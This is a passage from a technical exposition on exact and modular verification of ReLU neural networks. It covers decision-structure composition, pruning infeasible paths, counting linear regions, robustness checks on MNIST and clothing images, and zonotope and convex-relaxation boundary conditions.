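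The theorem depends only on the functions the structures compute, so an intermediate structure can be replaced with any smaller equivalent before the next layer is added, without changing the final function. Compositional minimisation required the same guarantee for transition systems. The first premise therefore holds, at least in exact arithmetic. It is fairly easy to meet, however, because composition carries over every leaf of the first part's structure, whereas an assumption in assume-guarantee reasoning would carry over only a short statement about u and v.

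### Comparing two networks

Since structures can be added and multiplied by constants, they can also be subtracted, and the difference between two networks is itself a decision structure. It equals 0 everywhere if and only if the networks compute the same function. Consider

g(x, y) = 2 · ReLU(x − y) + y − x,

which has one ReLU where the running example has two. Its structure has the leaf x − y for x > y and the leaf y − x otherwise. Subtracting it from the structure of the running example leaves 0 above and below the diagonal. On the diagonal itself it leaves 0 − (y − x), which is also 0 there because x = y. The two functions are the same.

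One cannot simply compare the two graphs, because decision structures have no standard form. Binary decision diagrams, a related data structure for functions of true-or-false variables, do have one, since equal functions have identical diagrams once the order of the variables is fixed. Schlüter and colleagues explain that this does not carry over to networks because a network's tests come from continuous weights, so two tests practically never coincide, and because tests from later layers depend on the results of earlier ones. Forcing all tests into one fixed order would typically produce a structure whose size is doubly exponential in the number of neurons.

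For trained networks, exact equality is usually too much to ask. The more useful notion is ε-similarity, which holds if two networks f and g never differ by more than ε. To check it, one computes

ReLU(f − g − ε) + ReLU(g − f − ε),

which is 0 wherever the difference is at most ε and otherwise gives the excess. With ε = 0.3, a difference of 0.4 gives 0.1 and a difference of 0.2 gives 0.

Both checks take time quadratic in the number of regions, because every region of one network may overlap every region of the other. Two structures with a thousand regions each can produce a difference with up to a million regions. The number of regions may itself be exponential in the number of neurons, so the checks may also take time exponential in the number of neurons. The result fully describes any failure. Each leaf with a non-zero value comes with the inequalities that describe where it applies, and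 its function gives the difference between the networks there.

### Two networks trained on exclusive or

Schlüter and colleagues tried this on two networks trained to compute exclusive or on the unit square. The task specifies the output only at the four corners. The networks had the same architecture but different training settings, and both came close to the required values. The architecture was much larger than that of the hand-made |x − y| network because training failed on all substantially smaller architectures.

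The difference structure was about twice the size of either network's structure, far below the quadratic worst case. Schlüter and colleagues read this as a sign that the networks are similar. The networks' outputs differed most in the middle of the square. The check for ε = 0.3 showed that they differ by more than 0.3 only in eight regions, all close to the centre.

The same networks can also be compared as classifiers, where an output of at least 0.5 means label 1. They then agree in the centre, even though their outputs differ most there, because two outputs can be 0.3 apart and still lie on the same side of 0.5. They disagree mainly along the diagonal borders between the labels, where a tiny difference in output can change the label. The algebra supports comparing either outputs or labels, and the choice depends on what the network is for.

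Because the functions have only two inputs, plotting them would have shown much of this, as Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment illustrates the operations but gives little evidence of how they behave on larger networks.

### What a verifier would report

Composition can also express the properties that verifiers check. *The power of typed affine decision structures* (Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues, 2023) composes the network with two other structures. The one in front passes inputs that satisfy the precondition to the network and sends all others to a leaf marked "undefined". The one behind turns the network's outputs into a label. For three outputs, it compares the first two and then compares the larger with the third. The classifier is robust around a reference input exactly when every feasible path in the composed structure ends at either the right label or "undefined".

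In the running example, with reference input (1, 0) and ε = 0.3, the precondition restricts x to values from 0.7 to 1 and y to values from 0 to 0.3. This ε is slightly above 0.25, the largest value for which the input's label is robust. Since x is always larger than y in this region, only the leaf x − y remains, and the labelling step adds the test x − y ≥ 0.5. The inputs that fail this test are the complete set of violations, and they form a small triangle with corners (0.7, 0.2), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.3) that covers about 6% of the permitted area.

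A verifier would stop after finding one point in it. *Learning to Split* (2025), which proposes a way of choosing case splits, includes a similarly small example. Its network computes

f(x₁, x₂) = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

for x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and the undesired outputs are those of at most −0.5. The input (0.3, 0.7) gives −0.6, so the answer is SAT. The decision structure has three feasible paths:

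| Inputs | Output | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 0 | 0 | none |
| x₁ > 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | −2x₁ | x₁ ≥ 0.25 |
| x₁ > x₂ | −x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5 |

Together the violations cover about 36% of the permitted inputs, compared with 6% in the first example. A single counterexample does not show this difference, which matters to anyone repairing the network. Nolte and colleagues suggest using the full description for debugging, generating new training samples, and finding the violation closest to the reference input.

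A decision structure gives more information than a yes or no, but it takes more work to build because it records each region even if a rough bound would have settled it. A verifier is therefore the better tool when a yes or no is enough. Branch and bound makes the same kind of case distinctions, but Schlüter points out that verifiers usually do not store the resulting tree. On handwritten digits, Nolte and colleagues could translate only quite small networks directly into decision structures.

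### Affinitree

In 2024 Schlüter and Steffen presented Affinitree, an open-source library that builds decision structures by composition. It is written in Rust and has a Python wrapper. The structures, called AffTrees, are stored as trees without the shared branches that the 2023 definition allows. Affinitree composes a network layer by layer and removes infeasible paths along the way.

Docs.rs' *affinitree 0.20.1* lists only linear and ReLU layers, while Docs.rs' *affinitree 0.23.0* also includes leaky ReLU, hard tanh and hard sigmoid, which are likewise piecewise linear. Piwheels' *affinitree* dates the newer version to April 2025. Users can also build structures for their own activation functions and compose them with the rest. One of the networks supplied with the library gives an idea of the intended scale. It classifies handwritten digits from seven numbers that summarise each image,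 and has three hidden layers of five neurons each.

For networks with many inputs, Affinitree can compute an exact structure on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. It composes the network with an affine map from the plane into the full input space, which makes many paths infeasible because their regions do not meet the plane. Schlüter used such slices to examine a classifier of 784-pixel clothing images that had three hidden layers of 15 neurons and was right on 84.9% of its test images. Each slice passed through an adversarial example, an image altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. In one slice around an image of a coat, the classifier labelled variations that still looked like a coat as a bag or trousers over whole regions.

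In another application, Schlüter used subtraction to test a network for bias. The network classified census data and had been trained with a penalty for unfairness. Composing it with two preconditions that differ only in a given person's recorded gender produces two classifiers, and any nonzero leaf in their difference marks a region where the classification depends on gender. In the most extreme slice, where only age and weekly working hours varied, such regions covered 72% of the area. This figure involves no sampling because the regions are exact polygons, but it describes only that slice and not the network's average behaviour.

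### Exact does not mean readable

Schlüter and colleagues call decision structures white-box models because people generally regard decision trees and linear models as understandable. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) similarly describes a ReLU network as "highly interpretable" within each region because every output there is a single linear function of the input. This is right in the sense that the coefficients of a leaf show exactly how the output responds to a small change in any input, as long as the change does not leave the region.

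A leaf like x − y is easy to read because it has two inputs with simple coefficients. For an image of 784 pixels and ten classes, a leaf has 7,840 weights and ten constants, and each test on the way to it has another 784 weights. Composition makes the structure harder to read because it rewrites every test in terms of the original pixels. Even if a neuron in a middle layer had a recognisable role, its test would appear in the final structure as a long weighted sum of pixels, with different weights on different paths.

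Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, are less optimistic about their own exact translation, which also covers convolutional and recurrent networks. They call the resulting trees "possibly too complex to understand" and use them to compute how much each input feature contributes to the output, for one decision, a region or the whole network. These scores follow directly from the network's weights, so they can be used to check popular explanation methods that only sample a network's behaviour. The popular methods gave different scores, and the differences grew in more complex cases. Monke and colleagues concede that "importance" can reasonably be defined in more than one way, so part of the difference may come from the choice of definition. Schlüter's thesis likewise leaves it to future work to turn the exact structures into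 explanations for people with little prior knowledge, which Schlüter expects to require abstraction, visualisation and help from psychologists and philosophers.

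## How the decision structure grows, and how it is pruned, as layers are added

The second premise is that simplifying the model after every added layer keeps it manageable. Compositional minimisation did this for the chain of twenty channels, keeping the model to at most 40 states at any time instead of up to a trillion. Decision structures also grow exponentially. Composition places the test of the next ReLU under every existing leaf, so each ReLU doubles the number of leaves, and 40 ReLUs produce 2^40, or about a trillion. Most of these leaves are usually unreachable, but removing them keeps the structure manageable only if few enough remain.

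### Removing paths that no input can follow

Schlüter uses ReLU(3·ReLU(x) + 2) as a small example of two ReLUs that cannot switch independently:

| Inner ReLU | Outer ReLU | Path condition | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x > 0 and 3x + 2 > 0 | 3x + 2 |
| on | off | x > 0 and 3x + 2 ≤ 0 | infeasible |
| off | on | x ≤ 0 and 2 > 0 | 2 |
| off | off | x ≤ 0 and 2 ≤ 0 | infeasible |

The outer ReLU's input is at least 2 for every x, so this ReLU is always active. Deleting the two infeasible paths reduces the tree to a single test, x > 0, with leaves 3x + 2 and 2.

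Solving a linear program for each path detects such paths automatically. A path condition is a list of linear inequalities, and the solver either finds an input that satisfies all of them or shows that none exists. It can stop at the first solution because there is nothing to optimise. This takes polynomial time, whereas the path conditions of ordinary computer programs can be much harder to check. A slightly larger linear program finds the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the region, which also reveals regions without volume, such as the diagonal in the |x − y| network.

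It is more efficient to prune infeasible paths after each composition, before the next layer extends them. If a path begins with x > 0 and 3x + 2 ≤ 0, later layers can only add conditions, which cannot make the contradictory ones satisfiable. The whole subtree below an infeasible prefix can therefore be removed. The test just above it can also be removed, because every input that reaches that test takes the same branch. In a balanced tree, pruning one infeasible path at the second level removes a quarter of the tree. In a tree for 30 ReLUs, an infeasible node at level 10 would otherwise have about a million descendants at the bottom level.

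Checking every prefix separately would take 2n − 2 linear programs for a tree with n leaves, one for each node below the root. Schlüter reduces the total to n by storing each program's solution as a witness, a concrete input that follows the path to that node. The witness either passes or fails the next test, which shows that one of the two branches is feasible, so only the other needs a linear program.

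The decision tree for the |x − y| network has six nodes below the root, four of them leaves, and four programs are enough to settle all six. The first program finds a point where x > y, say (1, 0), and the second finds one where x ≤ y, say (0, 1). Both branches then test whether y > x. The point (1, 0) fails this test, so we already know that the failing branch under x > y is reachable. A third program shows that the passing branch is empty, because x > y and y > x contradict each other. The point (0, 1) passes the test, so the passing branch under x ≤ y needs no check either, and a fourth program finds that the remaining branch contains the diagonal x = y.

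### Pruning 3,000 small networks

To measure how much this saves, Schlüter translated 3,000 networks with a depth of 2 to 4 and a width of 5 to 20. They were trained on six standard datasets with 4 to 30 input features, including measurements of irises, banknotes and breast tumours. Schlüter composed each network layer by layer, pruned after every composition, and recorded the number of nodes after pruning as a share of the number before.

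A share of 100% means that all the new branches are feasible. Because each ReLU doubles the last level of the tree before pruning, a share of 50% means that the level has not grown. At a steady 75%, the number of leaves would still grow exponentially, by a factor of 1.5 per ReLU, but it would reach about 190,000 after 30 ReLUs instead of a billion.

Infeasible paths appeared in every architecture, and they became more common with depth. The number of inputs also mattered, for a geometric reason. Each ReLU in the first hidden layer divides the input space along a flat boundary, a line if there are two inputs. In general position, m such boundaries divide a space of d dimensions into

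C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m boundaries. Two lines in a plane give four regions, which is every combination of on and off, but three lines give seven regions out of eight combinations. With four inputs and 20 ReLUs, only 6,196 of about a million combinations occur.

This also explains why Schlüter found that infeasible paths arise in the first hidden layer only if it has more neurons than the network has inputs. The |x − y| network is an exception that almost never occurs with trained weights. It has only two inputs and two ReLUs, but one pattern is impossible because both ReLUs have the same boundary line.

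Finally, a narrow layer makes more paths infeasible in the layers after it. If a layer reduces eight numbers to two, later layers cannot recover the other six dimensions. Their ReLUs then divide up a two-dimensional set, so fewer combinations of active and inactive ReLUs are possible.

The census network that Schlüter tested for gender bias has 40 ReLUs and, with the recorded gender fixed, six free inputs. Within a box of plausible inputs, the pruned trees had 81,803 nodes for men and 10,789 for women, compared with about two trillion without pruning. The larger tree has about 41,000 leaves, so on average each ReLU multiplied the number of leaves by 1.3 instead of 2. Subtracting one tree from the other could have produced 882 million nodes, but pruning kept the result to 808,713.

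### Why equal parts rarely merge

Much of the compactness of binary decision diagrams comes from a different simplification, merging subtrees that compute the same function. For example, a full decision tree that checks whether an odd number of n bits are 1 has 2^n leaves. But after reading some of the bits, one only needs to remember whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even. The subtrees at each level therefore compute at most two distinct functions, so merging leaves at most two nodes per level.

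This merging requires a normal form, which decision structures for networks lack. Even copies of the same layer end up with different tests, because composition rewrites the tests for each leaf.

Merging becomes possible once the leaves contain class labels instead of affine functions. If both branches of a test lead to the label "cat", the test is unnecessary. Schlüter removes such tests from the bottom up, which takes time proportional to the size of the tree. In preliminary trials, merging rarely continued for more than a few levels, but this can still remove many nodes because most nodes of a binary tree are near the bottom.

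Some redundancy comes from how the network is written. For instance, max(ReLU(x), ReLU(y)) and ReLU(max(x, y)) are the same function, but the first expression translates into eight paths and the second into four. Three of the eight are infeasible, so pruning leaves five, still one more than the second expression, whose paths are all feasible. Image classifiers sometimes apply ReLU and max pooling in direct succession, and there one can swap them by hand. Schlüter knows of no general automatic method for finding such improvements.

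### How many regions remain

Pruning infeasible paths cannot make the structure smaller than the number of activation patterns that occur, which can be larger than the number of pieces the function has. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) distinguishes six definitions of a linear region that researchers have used, sometimes without noticing the difference. One of its examples is a network with six ReLUs that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). Seven of the 64 conceivable patterns occur, so pruning infeasible paths would leave seven paths. Five of the seven patterns cover an area rather than just a line or a point. Four convex pieces are enough to describe the function, which uses only three different affine functions.

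In the worst case, the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Typical networks have far fewer. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove an upper bound on the average number of activation regions in a network with N neurons, d inputs and random weights. If N is at least d, the average per unit of volume is at most

(T·N)^d / d!,

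where T is a constant that depends on how steeply the neurons respond to the input and how concentrated their biases are. Depth does not appear in the formula. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), an earlier paper by Hanin and Rolnick, had conjectured this bound. For the whole input space, they give a heuristic argument that the average is at most about N^d / d!.

A neuron creates many regions only if it switches on and off repeatedly as the input changes. Its value then has to cross zero many times, which requires either very large swings or finely coordinated weights. Random initialisation is unlikely to produce either, and both seem hard to reach through training.

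Hanin and Rolnick tested this by training networks with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task that should favour many regions. The formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The networks started with close to that number, and training increased the count by no more than a small constant factor. The proof does not guarantee this, because T could grow during training, so the evidence for trained networks is experimental. Hanin and Rolnick expected similar results for convolutional networks but had not verified the details.

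The bound also shows why infeasible paths become more common with depth. If the number of regions grows like N^d, for N neurons and d inputs, then with four inputs the thirty-first neuron doubles the number of paths but adds only about 14% more regions. Most of the new paths must therefore be infeasible. For the census network, with six free inputs and 40 ReLUs, the formula for flat boundaries gives about 4.6 million regions. The pruned tree was much smaller, partly because it covered only a box in the input space.

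The bound is of little help for images because the number of inputs is now the exponent. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the bound becomes 2^N, which is no better than listing all the patterns. This is true of a network with 784 input pixels and a few hundred neurons.

The size for a particular network is also hard to predict. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, even with one hidden layer. Under the definitions that depend only on the function, even approximating the count roughly is NP-hard with three or more hidden layers. Some recent algorithms start in one region and move to its neighbours instead of building and pruning a tree, but they still have to visit every region.

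Deciding whether a network has more than one linear region under these definitions is already NP-complete with two hidden layers. Stargalla and colleagues prove this by turning a formula into a network whose output is positive only near the formula's satisfying assignments. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, the network outputs zero everywhere, however many activation patterns it has. Checking whether two such networks compute the same function is therefore also hard.

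### A thousand pieces and a constant output

A network can also have many regions that its last layer makes irrelevant. The tent map

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, and falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. Applying it to its own output produces two tents side by side, with four pieces. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, so ten applications give 1,024.

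The network that computes this has ten layers of two ReLUs, which allow 2^20, or about a million, activation patterns. Values between 0 and 1 stay between 0 and 1, so the first ReLU in each layer is on except at isolated points, and only the second divides the inputs. Pruning therefore removes all but 1,024 patterns. The remaining patterns are all feasible, and each has a different affine function.

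If we add a final layer that multiplies the result by zero, the whole network becomes constant, and a structure with one leaf describes it. But a structure built from the input still grows from 2 leaves to 4 to 8 and eventually to 1,024, and these merge only when the final layer's zero weight makes them all equal.

Composition is associative, so one can also build the structure backwards from the output. The final layer is a single leaf with the value 0. Placing the tenth tent map in front of it gives at most four leaves, all with the value 0, which merge into one. The same happens with each earlier tent map, so the structure never has more than four leaves and the 1,024 pieces never appear.

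Schlüter points out that a network whose last activation function is constantly zero has one linear region but can have arbitrarily many activation patterns. A trained network is unlikely to have a final weight of exactly zero, but labels can have a similar effect when many different affine functions lead to the same class.

The comparison with the chain of channels also fails here. The states of the reduced chain could merge because an observer of the inputs and outputs could not distinguish them, and adding another channel did not change that. In a partly built network, two leaves with different affine functions must stay separate because a later layer's output might depend on the difference, and checking whether it does requires examining the rest of the network.

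### Building from the input or from the output

Each direction uses a different half of the property. A precondition restricts the inputs, so it helps when building from the input. Suppose that x lies between 0 and 1/1,024 and that the network consists of the ten tent maps without the zero weight. Each of the first nine maps doubles the value it receives, so the value before the tenth map is at most 1/2, and every input stays on the rising side of every tent. Apart from the point x = 0, building from the input produces only one feasible path at each step. Building from the output without this information would again produce 1,024 pieces.

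A postcondition helps when the structure is built backward from the output, because it limits what one needs to know about the output. Suppose the output must never exceed 1. The tent map satisfies this for every real number, since its peak is exactly 1. Composing the last tent map with the test "output at most 1" therefore gives a structure whose feasible paths all end in "yes". This structure merges into a single leaf, so the other nine maps don't need to be composed. Building from the input would go through all 1,024 pieces before reaching the test.

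Building from the output has its own weakness, because it can temporarily keep branches that earlier layers rule out. In ReLU(3·ReLU(x) + 2), if h is the output of the inner ReLU, the outer ReLU's test is 3h + 2 > 0. Until the inner ReLU is added, h could be any number, so both branches are feasible. The branch where 3h + 2 ≤ 0 can be removed only once the inner ReLU is added and h can no longer be negative. Krimm and Mounier's intermediate models had the same problem, since a component considered alone can behave in ways that its surroundings would prevent.

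For some questions, neither direction helps. If x can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the inputs for which the output exceeds 1/2 form 512 separate intervals, and an exact description has to include all of them. A verifier that only has to decide whether such an input exists could stop after finding one.

### Handwritten digits with fewer inputs

Nolte and colleagues combined preconditions with a reduction in the number of inputs. They call the first step precondition projection. Placing the precondition's structure before the network makes paths entirely outside the region of interest infeasible, and pruning removes them.

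They applied this to local robustness on MNIST, a standard dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Even a small region around an image is 784-dimensional, which is why direct translation worked only for quite small networks. To reduce the dimension, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. The 784 pixel values are then replaced by k numbers, the image's coordinates along the first k of these directions.

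Nolte and colleagues describe four ways to check robustness, with very different guarantees:

| What one analyses | What finding no counterexample proves |
|---|---|
| The original network on all pixels | The original network is robust |
| The original network, with changes only along k directions | Nothing about other changes |
| The original network with a PCA step in front, which reduces each image to k numbers and reconstructs it | The modified network is robust on all pixels |
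| A new network trained directly on the k numbers | The new network, together with its PCA step, is robust on all pixels |

The analysis in the second row can find genuine counterexamples, but it cannot prove robustness, because a harmful change may lie in a direction it leaves out. The last two approaches avoid this problem by changing the network so that it uses only k numbers computed from the image. A change to the pixels can then affect the answer only by changing those numbers.

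Each of the k numbers is a weighted sum of the pixels, so if no pixel changes by more than ε, each number changes by at most ε times the total of its absolute weights. For a direction of length 1 in 784 dimensions, this total is at most √784 = 28, and for the first six directions of MNIST it was at most about 20. A proof that the label stays the same while the k numbers change by up to 0.3 therefore covers pixel changes of up to 0.3/20 = 0.015, or just under four levels on a scale of 255 grey levels.

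The networks in the experiment had five layers of ten neurons each and were trained on the reduced inputs:

| Inputs | Accuracy on test images | Nodes in the structure around one image |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 51 |
| 6 | 74% | about 4,600 |
| 784 (no reduction) | 91% | – |

With two inputs, the result can be drawn as a map. In the example, the network correctly classified an image of a 9, and the structure covered changes of up to 0.3 in each input. It disproved robustness in that region by showing exactly where the network gives other answers. One counterexample looked almost identical to the original, but the network labelled it a 5. A proof for this region would have established robustness to pixel changes of 0.015, but the result leaves that robustness neither proved nor disproved. The image corresponding to a counterexample may differ from the original by more than 0.015 in some pixels.

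Nolte and colleagues argue that changing the network is acceptable because it comes from heuristic training and has no value beyond the accuracy of its predictions. This is reasonable for a developer who can train a new network, but it does not help anyone who has to assess an existing one. The loss of accuracy is also considerable. Reducing the inputs by a factor of ten kept accuracy at 90%, but left around 78 inputs for a network with 50 neurons. When there are more inputs than neurons, the average bound again allows every activation pattern, and the networks that were easy to analyse were inaccurate.

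### Where the method stops scaling

Schlüter concludes that the approach works well for small networks but larger ones require too many linear programs. The networks in the thesis's applications and the MNIST study have between 10 and about 50 ReLUs, and each analysis relies on having few free inputs. The census network has six, the structures for clothing images cover two-dimensional slices, and the digit classifiers take two or six numbers as input.

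The collision-avoidance networks from the verification competition, ACAS Xu, show how quickly the number of regions grows even under favourable conditions. They have five inputs and 300 ReLUs, for which the average-case formula gives 300^5/5!, or about 20 billion regions over the whole input space. Checking that many leaves at a thousand linear programs per second would take nearly eight months. A precondition would reduce the number by an amount that depends on the property. α,β-CROWN solved all of the competition's ACAS Xu instances without listing the regions.

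## What has to be known at the boundary between two parts of a network

The third premise is that there is a condition at the boundary between two parts of a network that is short, provable and sufficient. Let N1 be the earlier part of the network and N2 the later part, so the whole network computes N2(N1(x)). The property to prove consists of a precondition A, which is a set of inputs, and a postcondition G, which is a set of acceptable outputs. A boundary condition is a set I of values at the layer where the two parts meet.

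### When a boundary condition works

The proof has two steps. One shows that N1 maps every input in A to a point in I, and the other that N2 maps every point in I to an output in G. Let the image N1(A) be the set of values that N1 produces from inputs in A, and let the preimage N2⁻¹(G) be the set of values from which N2 produces an acceptable output. Both steps succeed exactly when

N1(A) ⊆ I ⊆ N2⁻¹(G).

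If the property is true, the image lies inside the preimage, so a suitable I exists. The image is the strictest choice, and the preimage is the most permissive, like the weakest assumption for a transition system. If the property is false, some input in A leads to a value outside the preimage, so no I works. A true property therefore remains provable in principle after the network is cut in two. In practice, the proof depends on whether some set between the image and the preimage is simple enough to write down and check.

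The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's project proposal *Modular verification of neural networks* also says that conditions should be easy to verify for the parts and strong enough to prove the overall property. Kern and Teuber state the scheme more generally in *Modular Verification of Neural Networks*. Their condition on the earlier part may relate the intermediate values to the input, and their condition on the later part relates the intermediate values to the output. A third step shows that the two conditions together imply the property. For the |x − y| network, the bound h1 ≤ (x − y + 1)/2 is a condition of the first kind because it relates h1 to the input.

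Conditions that are both short and easy to check probably cannot exist for every true property. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. If every true property had a short boundary condition whose two steps could be checked in polynomial time, that condition would be a short proof that no counterexample exists. Every problem in NP would then have short proofs for "no" answers as well as "yes" answers, which most complexity theorists believe to be false. This argument covers only the worst case and does not establish how often trained networks have such conditions.

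### Why no box works for |x − y|

The |x − y| network can be cut after its two ReLUs, so that N1 computes h1 = ReLU(x − y) and h2 = ReLU(y − x), and N2 adds them. The inputs come from the unit square, and the property is that the output is at most 1. Since x − y and y − x are never both positive, the image of the unit square under N1 consists of two line segments, from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The preimage of the property under N2 is the half-plane h1 + h2 ≤ 1, which contains both segments, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge.

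A box gives a separate range for each neuron, as interval arithmetic does. The tightest box around the image is [0, 1]². Its ranges are exact, but it contains the point (1, 1), where the output is 2. Any box that contains both (1, 0) and (0, 1) also contains (1, 1), so no single box can prove the property.

The short inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 1 works as a boundary condition, but N2 only adds the two numbers, so proving the inequality for N1 is the same as the original problem. Linear bounds solve it easily here. Proving a boundary condition can be harder in other cases, such as the maximum-cut networks, which join copies of the |x − y| network. For the triangle, applying h1 + h2 ≤ 1 to each copy bounds the total by 3, although its true maximum is 2, and no set of linear inequalities that each involve only one or two copies can prove the bound of 2. For a large graph, a single inequality about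 the total is still enough, but finding the smallest valid bound means solving the maximum-cut problem.

Another way to prove the property for the |x − y| network is to split the inputs at x = y. Where x ≥ y, h2 is 0 and h1 lies between 0 and 1. Where x ≤ y, h1 is 0 and h2 lies between 0 and 1. Each half has its own box, in which h1 + h2 is at most 1. Halving the ranges of x and y also works, but gives four boxes instead of two. The proof therefore has to account for how the neurons depend on each other, either with a relation in the boundary condition or by dividing the inputs.

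Rewriting the network cannot always make box bounds exact. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier proof that, for every ReLU network that computes |x|, interval arithmetic gives inexact bounds on some range of inputs.

### Conditions that relate neurons to one another

A zonotope is the simplest common way to record relations between neurons. It is the set of all points

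c + β1g1 + β2g2 + … + βqgq,

where c is a fixed centre, the g's are fixed vectors, and each factor β can take any value from −1 to 1. Several neurons can depend on the same factor, so their values rise and fall together. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, describe a zonotope as the shadow of a cube with one dimension for each factor.

In the running example, x − y can serve as a shared factor d, since it lies between −1 and 1. ReLU(d) always lies between d/2 and d/2 + 1/2, and ReLU(−d) between −d/2 and −d/2 + 1/2. This gives

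h1 = d/2 + e1, h2 = −d/2 + e2,

where e1 and e2 lie between 0 and 1/2. When N2 adds the two neurons, d cancels and the sum is at most 1. The zonotope contains impossible points, such as those with negative h1, but none of them gives a bad output.

The main kinds of condition differ in what they can record:

| Condition | What it records | Proves that \|x − y\| is at most 1? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
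| Box | A range for each neuron | No | Two numbers per neuron |
| Zonotope | Neurons as sums of shared factors | Yes | New factors for ReLUs that may be on or off |
| Polyhedron | Any set of linear inequalities | Yes | Possibly exponentially many inequalities |
| Union of polyhedra | Several separate cases | Yes | Possibly exponentially many cases |
| Activation patterns | Which neurons are on or off | Only together with a box | Many patterns may be needed |

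In the last row, the statement that h1 and h2 are never both on allows two patterns but does not limit how large either value can be. Combined with the box [0, 1]², it implies that h1 + h2 is at most 1.

More expressive conditions can also be harder to prove. Proving that every output of N1 lies in a polyhedron with k inequalities takes k verification queries, one for each inequality. For a union of m such polyhedra, the verifier must show that no output lies outside all of them. Such an output would violate at least one inequality of each polyhedron, so there are up to k^m combinations to rule out. Splitting the inputs and assigning each piece to one polyhedron avoids these combinations, if one can find a suitable split.

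Zonotopes succeed on |x − y| partly because the function depends only on x − y. The maximum of x and y on the unit square is harder. It equals y + ReLU(x − y), and the same calculation gives (x + y)/2 + e with e at most 1/2, so the upper bound is 3/2 instead of 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no ReLU network computing max(x, y) allows exact bounds on every box, even with the triangle relaxation, which is the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately. For convex functions of one variable, networks that allow exact bounds always exist.

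A multi-neuron relaxation considers several neurons together. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that one additional relation solves the problem for max(x, y). Let c = ReLU(x − y). Since x and y are at most 1, c is at most 1 − y whether the ReLU is on (c = x − y) or off (c = 0). The output, c + y, is therefore at most 1. The triangle relaxation misses this inequality because it relates c only to x − y. The argument extends to the maximum of any number of inputs by taking them one at a time.

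### Where every convex condition fails

Boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra are all convex. A convex boundary condition has to contain the convex hull of the image, the smallest convex set around it, so it can work only if this hull lies inside the preimage. When N2 is affine and G is convex, the preimage is also convex, so it contains the hull whenever it contains the image. When N2 has ReLUs, the preimage may not be convex, and it may contain the image but not the hull.

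Mao and colleagues give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. The earlier part computes

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5), u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5),

and the later part outputs |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The output is always at least 1. If both ReLUs are on, u1 + u2 = −2x1 − 1, which is at most 1, so the two distances from 1 add up to at least 1. If either is off, its own distance from 1 is already 1.

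No convex condition on u1 and u2 can prove this. N1 maps the input (−1, −1) to (2, 0) and (−1, 1) to (0, 2). Every convex set that contains these two points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), which N1 never produces and where the later part outputs 0. The convex hull already takes all neurons at the boundary into account, so adding more convex relations between u1 and u2 does not help.

In general, no convex relaxation that works layer by layer can give better bounds than applying the later part to the convex hull of the image. The error can be arbitrarily large, since multiplying the output weights by a constant also multiplies the error. Mao and colleagues extend this result to relaxations that treat several layers together. They show that if a relaxation can consider only a fixed fraction of the layers at once, less than the whole, there is some network for which it cannot give exact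 bounds. They construct this network by inserting layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, until the two parts are too far apart for the relaxation to consider together. They call this limit the "universal convex barrier" and prove a version of it for sigmoid and tanh as well. All the proofs are formalised in the proof-checking language Lean.

The theorem concerns the worst network for a given method, so it does not rule out good convex conditions for a particular network. For every continuous piecewise-linear function, there is a ReLU network that computes it and whose output range the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. However, the proof constructs this network by clipping the output to its exact range, so that range must already be known.

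Splitting the inputs is the more practical remedy. The strongest layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds if the image of each piece remains convex at every layer. In the example, it is enough to split the inputs by which of u1 and u2 are on. N1 then maps each of the four pieces to a triangle, a line segment or a point. With more layers, the number of pieces may grow exponentially. Under the stopping rules that Mao and colleagues use, branch and bound with the strongest multi-neuron relaxation never needs more pieces in the worst case than with a relaxation of individual neurons, and for some networks it needs exponentially fewer. However, each piece takes more computation to bound, and computing the strongest relaxation is demanding for large networks.

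A union of polyhedra avoids the convex barrier. If the set of inputs is a polyhedron, its image under a piecewise-linear network is a finite union of polyhedra, so an exact condition of this form always exists. The difficulty is again the number of polyhedra.

### Conditions from activation patterns

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, made an early attempt to find boundary conditions automatically. They looked for patterns that fix some neurons of a layer as on or off and leave the others free. Such a pattern describes a convex set at that layer, but usually a union of many polyhedra in the network's input space, because different combinations of active neurons in earlier layers can lead to the same pattern.

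To find candidates, they ran the network on many inputs and recorded which neurons were on and what label the network gave. A decision-tree learner then searched for on/off patterns that predicted the label. The verifier Reluplex checked whether a candidate pattern implied the desired output, and then whether every input in the precondition led to that pattern.

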